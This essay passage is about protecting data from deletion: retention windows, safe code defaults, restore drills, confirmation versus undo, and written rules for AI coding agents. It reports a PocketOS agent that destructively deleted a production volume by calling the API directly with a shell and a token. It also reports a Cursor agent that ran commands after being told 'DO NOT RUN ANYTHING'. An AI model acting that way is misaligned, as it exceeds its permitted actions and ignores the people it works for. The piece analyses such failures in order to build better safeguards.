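A default protects data only if it applies to every deletion route. Railway's change closed the gap between the API and the dashboard, but wiping a volume, which empties it and keeps it in place, is still different from deleting it. In *Production Data Loss*, muckenhammer-create (2026) reported accidentally replacing a database volume six days after the change. The reply offered the 48-hour restore only if the user had deleted the old volume, not if they had wiped it. Roboflow's more thorough trash covers deletions through the dashboard, the API, its Python library and the command line, and users can restore items through all four.

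Whether a deleted volume can be recovered depends on the provider. NetApp, a storage company, keeps deleted volumes in a recovery queue for at least 12 hours by default. At Akamai, a cloud provider, deleting a volume can't be undone, according to its reference page *Delete a volume*. The two commands look much the same, so an agent that learned from one service that deletion is safe could easily be wrong about another.

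The safe behaviour should also be the one that happens when the caller leaves something out. In an earlier post, *How We Oops-Proofed Infrastructure Deletion on Railway*, Abdelwahab published part of the code behind the 48-hour window. In simplified form, it worked like this:

```
if the caller did not ask for a delay,
   or the user is missing,
   or the ID of the change is missing:
       delete now
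otherwise:
       delete in 48 hours
```

A program that forgot any of the three got a permanent deletion. The code would be safer the other way round:

```
if the caller asked for immediate deletion
   and has permission to purge:
       delete now
otherwise:
       delete in 48 hours
```

With this version, if someone forgets the setting, the result is two days of storage. By the same reasoning, UniSuper's blank field should have meant "no end date".

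Backups need to survive the deletion of the original data. Railway's current guide, *Back Up and Restore Postgres*, still says that wiping a volume deletes all of its backups, and that only copies kept outside the project survive if the project or volume is deleted. This seems to conflict with Abdelwahab's statement about delayed backup deletion, although both could be true if the backups are deleted once the 48 hours are over. Either way, customers need a copy that the agent's token can't reach.

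A restore has to bring back an item's identifiers and connections, as Atlassian learned, and it also has to cancel any scheduled purge. In *cancel deletion of reattached Postgres volume*, a Railway customer, egartei5, describes accidentally deleting a database service, re-creating it and attaching the old volume. The website worked again, but Railway was still due to destroy the volume on 12 August, so the customer asked for help. An agent that checked only whether the website was working would have reported success, and the site would have failed again when the volume was destroyed.

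Whoever deletes something should be able to find out how to undo it. *Attach and detach on a soft-deleted volume didn't work as expected* (2026), a forum post from July, describes a team that deleted a development database it was still using and tried to recover the volume from the command line. Railway's tool reported that the volume was attached, but the team couldn't open any files and lost the data. The way to restore the volume was a link that Railway had e-mailed to the workspace's administrators. An agent that works only from the command line would have failed in the same way, and it might not tell anyone to check their e-mail.

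A service's response to a deletion should also state what it has kept, until when, and how to restore it. In August 2026, meirelon, in *Detached volumes can't be deleted*, reported a volume that seemed impossible to remove. Each deletion returned a success message, but the volume stayed on the list, so meirelon tried other methods, making five attempts in all. The first had worked, and the volume was in its 48-hour retention period. As meirelon pointed out, a message such as "queued for deletion — retained for 48h" would have ended the search at once. Without such a message, an agent might look for a stronger command.

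Finally, someone has to practise the restore. Atlassian had tested the recovery of one site but never of hundreds together, and it planned quarterly exercises with fake sites after the incident. Railway's guide describes a small version for a single database:

1. Restore a backup into an empty test database.
2. Compare the number of rows in each table with the live database.
3. Look at a few recent rows in the most important tables.
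4. Write down how long the restore took and how old the backup was.

The last step shows a company how long recovery really takes and how much recent work it would lose. An agent could run this exercise every week, as long as it can write only to the test database. A person should choose the checks, since an agent may accept a restore that finished without errors but brought back the wrong data.

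### Undo compared with confirmation

Crane's main demand is that destructive calls require a confirmation step that an agent can't complete. He suggests typing the volume's name or approving the deletion by text message or e-mail. Typing the name wouldn't stop an agent, which can copy it from the volume list. The approval has to go through a channel that the agent can't use, so e-mail would work only if the agent had no access to the inbox.

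Even a person's approval often fails as a safeguard, and the psychology of human error helps explain why. Psychologists distinguish slips, in which someone intends the right action but performs another, from mistakes, in which someone correctly carries out a wrong intention. Clicking the wrong file is a slip, while deleting the intended file because of a false belief about its contents is a mistake in this narrower sense.

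A prompt such as "Delete invoice.pdf?" can help someone who has made a slip notice the wrong name. It does little for someone acting on a wrong belief, because it describes exactly what they intend to do. Atlassian's staff, who believed that their list contained apps, and antjanlaban, who believed that the volume was the spare one, would probably both have answered yes.

A prompt can still help in these cases if it includes a fact that contradicts the mistaken belief. Atlassian's staff would have learned nothing new from "Delete 883 items?", but "Delete 883 entire customer sites?" might well have stopped them. Crane suggests that Railway could name the service using a volume. Writing such a prompt requires knowing what people are likely to get wrong, which is easier after an incident.

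Undo works for slips and wrong beliefs alike, as long as someone notices within the retention window. It also takes much less of people's attention, as an invented example shows. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 deletions, ten of them wrong. A person spends ten seconds on each prompt and catches half the errors. With undo and a seven-day window, nobody has to approve anything, one of the ten errors comes to light too late, and each of the other nine takes five minutes to restore:

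| | Confirm each deletion | Undo within seven days |
|---|---|---|
| Time spent | 1,000 × 10 seconds = 2 hours 47 minutes | 9 × 5 minutes = 45 minutes |
| Errors that become permanent | 5 | 1 |

Someone facing 1,000 prompts would probably catch fewer than half of the mistakes, because approval fatigue sets in quickly. But a restore like Atlassian's takes far longer than five minutes. Even in the recoverable mode, the script would probably have taken 883 sites offline until staff restored them, so a prompt before the main run would have been worth the interruption.

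The two safeguards therefore suit different deletions. An agent can reasonably soft-delete a few files without asking. A person should approve any purge, any deletion that takes a live service offline, and any deletion much larger than the task normally requires. Railway's dashboard already combined the two safeguards. According to Abdelwahab, it let only administrators make destructive changes, asked for a second login code if the user had set one up, and then still waited 48 hours.

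### Whether a safety net encourages careless deletion

People may take less care when deleting something if they know they can undo it. This is called risk compensation. Some economists have claimed, for example, that drivers take more risks when they wear seat belts. An agent could also become less careful if its instructions say that everything it deletes goes to the trash.

How much this matters depends on how many more mistakes the safety net would cause. Let *m* be the number of mistaken deletions without it, *k* the factor by which it increases them, and *s* the share that people discover too late to restore. The safety net reduces permanent losses as long as:

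```
k × m × s < m
k < 1 / s
```

In the earlier invented example, mistaken deletions would have to increase about sixfold with a two-day retention window, tenfold with seven days or a hundredfold with 30 days before the window increased permanent losses. Increases that large seem unlikely. But the formula counts only permanent losses. It leaves out the time someone spends restoring data after each extra mistake and any service outage in the meantime.

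A safety net that people or agents wrongly believe exists is much more dangerous, because *s* is then 1 and any extra carelessness leads directly to more losses. Railway's customers faced this risk for months because the documentation described a 48-hour window that the API didn't have. An agent that had read about the window could have concluded that a deletion through the API was safe to try. If the PocketOS agent guessed that its call would affect only staging, it made the same kind of error by expecting a limit on the damage that wasn't there.

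Researchers could easily measure the effect in models by giving an agent the same clean-up tasks under three conditions and counting the files it wrongly deletes in each. They would tell the agent that deletion is recoverable, that it is permanent, or nothing about whether it can be undone. The YoloFS tests don't show whether the effect exists, because they measured whether agents repaired damage, not how freely they deleted files.

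To guard against complacency, Atlassian's new policy is to treat soft deletes as high-risk operations that need a review and a staged rollout. That makes sense for entire customer sites. For an agent tidying a downloads folder, it would bring back most of the interruptions that the trash is meant to avoid. A limit on how many files the agent can move to the trash before it has to ask would work better there.

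### Rules that tell agents to prefer reversible actions

Developers also try to prevent destructive actions with written rules, such as OpenClaw's instruction to prefer trash over `rm`. In its explanation, the PocketOS agent quoted a stricter system rule never to run "destructive/irreversible git commands" unless the user explicitly asks for them. Crane says the wording matches Cursor's documented instructions and his own project's rules.

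The rule names only Git commands, and deleting a volume isn't one. Afterwards, the agent described deleting a volume as far worse than the commands the rule listed and said it should have asked. It could evidently apply the principle when questioned, but it didn't when it made the call. A rule about the effect, such as "don't permanently delete anything the user hasn't named", would at least have covered the case.

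Such a rule is still hard to follow if the agent can't tell which actions are reversible. Before May 2026, deleting a Railway volume was reversible in the dashboard but not through the API. An agent had to know this to choose the safer route, and antjanlaban, who was working with the same API, apparently didn't know it. Under a practical rule, the agent would look up what happens to deleted data on the specific route it is about to use, and treat the deletion as permanent if it can't find out.

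OpenAI's workplace tests with an approval policy showed that rules have some effect. But Crane cites a December 2025 case in which a Cursor user typed "DO NOT RUN ANYTHING" and the agent acknowledged the instruction, then ran more commands. He concludes that instructions to a model are only advice, and that enforcement has to happen in the API, the token system and the code that carries out deletions.

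Railway has reached much the same view, although it also relies partly on better tools for agents. Abdelwahab writes that Railway's MCP server makes it impossible for an agent to go rogue because it offers a fixed set of tools and short-lived access. That claim is too strong, because an agent can bypass those tools, as the PocketOS agent did. It had a shell and a token from a file, and an agent with both could still call the API directly. The 48-hour delay now applies to that call too, whether or not the agent has read any rules.
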